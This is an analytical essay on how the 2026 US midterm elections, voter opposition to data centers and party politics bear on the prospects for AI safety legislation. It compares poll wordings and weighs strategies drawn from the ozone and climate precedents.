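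Money may influence politicians more by scaring them than by swaying votes. If a lawmaker drops a bill to avoid becoming a target, the election results won't show it. In September, Wilkins (2026) argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that neither party was willing to run against the AI industry, despite what voters wanted. After the November results, politicians have less reason to be afraid.

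Some of the advertising also gave voters party cues. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes an ad that a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, ran in Kansas. The ad promoted AI but warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit". The group's candidate lost, but a Republican who saw the ad may still have learned that the other side wants to regulate AI.

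### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. Associated Press' *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that they also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, all on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had promised to halt approvals of new ones.

In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) reports that voters also decided 47 local measures on data centers. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them and took about 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes.

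Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters data centers were a top issue. Lundry, a pollster, thinks voters cared mostly about the cost of living and saw data centers as the part of it they could vote against. The figures depend heavily on the question:

| What voters said about data centers | Poll | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A crucial or major factor in their vote (with AI) | NBC News exit poll | 56 |
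| Crucial | AP Voter Poll | about 25 |
| The most important issue | TrueDot | 3 |
| Influenced their vote "a lot" or "some", asked directly | TrueDot | 57 |
| The same, after first asking whether it influenced them at all | TrueDot | 33 |

The evidence favors Lundry's reading. The last two rows come from an experiment in which TrueDot randomly gave each half of its sample a different version of the question, so the wording probably accounts for most of the 24-point difference. OpenAI paid for the survey, which is a reason for caution about its conclusions, but the experiment would be hard to rig. In the NBC poll, about 90 percent also called corruption and the cost of living crucial or major factors, so data centers were well down the list.

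CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. But that would have happened even if data centers hadn't changed a single vote. In its exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed having one in their community. Suppose the electorate was 35 percent Democrats, 30 percent independents and 35 percent Republicans, that partisans all voted for their own party, and that independents split evenly. The Democratic share of the opponents' votes would then be

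$$\frac{0.35 \times 0.87 + 0.15 \times 0.78}{0.35 \times 0.87 + 0.30 \times 0.78 + 0.35 \times 0.62} \approx 0.56$$

Most Republicans who opposed data centers still voted Republican. To show that the issue changed how people voted, pollsters would have to follow the same people through the campaign, or compare similar districts with and without a planned data center.

Voters were also reacting to local effects. In a New Jersey poll that Lundry cites, people split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 65 percent opposed one in their own town. Asked what worried them most about data centers, 23 percent of TrueDot's respondents said electricity bills and 15 percent said harms from AI. As with flood defenses in Florida, opposition to a visible local problem crossed party lines, but it is weak evidence of demand for laws against a future catastrophe.

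The election may still help such laws, because the new majority decides what Congress discusses. According to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan plans one bill requiring independent experts to test leading AI models and another on companies' liability for harm. Committee chairs will also be able to make AI executives testify. But Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, named electricity costs from data centers among his priorities, and the agenda described in *Democratic leaders outline agenda after sweeping Congress in midterms* (Reed and Freeman, 2026) centers on high costs, corruption and Trump's nominees. Democrats could satisfy many voters who were angry about data centers without passing anything on catastrophic risk.

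Democrats may also be starting to build a reputation as the better party on part of the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Climate Power, an advocacy group, said an exit poll showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power wants Democrats to campaign on the subject, so it has an interest in that result, and a lead in one election doesn't establish a lasting reputation. Before the election, polls showed that neither party consistently led on AI as a whole.

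### Keeping a risk out of party conflict

People who want action on a long-term risk disagree about whether to seek public attention. The case for working quietly is that politicians compromise more easily when their voters aren't watching. Frances Lee found in *Beyond Ideology* (2009) that senators divided more along party lines when a president had taken up an issue, even if it had little to do with ideology. The hydrofluorocarbon law is an example of what quiet work can achieve. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, suggests in Claims Journal that Democrats could try to add AI rules to the routine bills Congress has to pass every year. A requirement to test AI models might pass quietly that way.

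But the manufacturers wanted the hydrofluorocarbon law. When an industry opposes a law, low public attention mostly helps the industry, since its lobbyists attend meetings that voters never hear about. It may also be too late to keep public attention off AI. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026) reports that campaigns spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television ads featuring data centers. Technical rules for advanced models are still obscure enough for specialists to negotiate, though perhaps not for long.

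### Raising its profile in both parties

Other campaigners think a law that imposes real costs needs public pressure from both parties, because passing it takes votes from both. Their best precedent is the ozone layer, which was front-page news in the 1980s. In 1988 the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve a treaty to protect it, with Ronald Reagan's support. AI has some of the same advantages. In a September poll for Politico described by Wilkins, 55 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats said that if they were developing AI and saw signs it could destroy humanity, they would stop.

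Public First has tried to build such a coalition. In July, its affiliated nonprofit announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress it considered friendly to AI safety, according to the Arizona Capitol Times. If Republicans who take up the issue win their primaries, others may take it up too.

Climate change is a counterexample. It too had prominent Republican advocates in 2008, but the party turned against climate action within a few years. Ozone depletion was also an easier problem, because a few companies made the harmful chemicals and were developing substitutes. Campaigners can recruit speakers from both parties, but they can't stop a president or party leader from starting a partisan dispute over an issue, and a party gains more from such a dispute when voters care more about it.

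### Accepting one party as its champion

If the parties will fight over an issue anyway, it may be better to have one party firmly committed than two mildly interested. Egan's research suggests that a party that owns an issue will put it first when it gets the chance, and the Inflation Reduction Act shows how much a narrow majority can then do. Waiting for the other party can also delay action for years, and American climate policy achieved little in 12 years of waiting after 2010.

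A rough way to compare strategies is to multiply a law's chance of passing ($p$) by its yearly benefit ($b$) and the number of years it lasts ($t$):

$$\text{expected benefit} = p \times b \times t$$

Suppose a one-party law has a 50 percent chance of passing, would provide 10 units of benefit a year and would last three years. A cross-party law has a 20 percent chance of passing, would provide 5 units a year and would last 15 years. Both have an expected total benefit of 15 units, but the comparison changes if some years matter more than others. Someone who expects the most dangerous period in AI development to come within five years should care less about whether a law survives until 2040 and more about having one soon.

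The champion strategy is harder to use for AI, however, because reconciliation can include subsidies and taxes but generally not safety tests or licensing. Democrats therefore can't repeat what they did in 2022. An ordinary bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate and, until January 2029, Trump's signature. If Merkley and Stecula are right that Republicans became skeptical of climate change because Democrats championed it, the more Democrats champion AI safety, the harder those votes could be to get.

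Organizations are already forming along party lines. In June, two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance, backed by union members and AI safety researchers, to oppose Leading the Future. Such allies could make Democrats work harder on AI, but they could also become gatekeepers who reject a compromise as too weak, as the unions did with health care.

Attention may not produce a law under any of these strategies. The journalist Casey Newton points out in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) that Congress argued about social media for years after the 2016 election and never passed meaningful regulation, leaving the companies mostly to the courts. Another journalist, Shakeel Hashim, is more hopeful and predicts that Congress will pass a law on the most advanced AI models in early 2027 and that Trump might even sign it. Mills, the Raymond James analyst, thinks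 a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.
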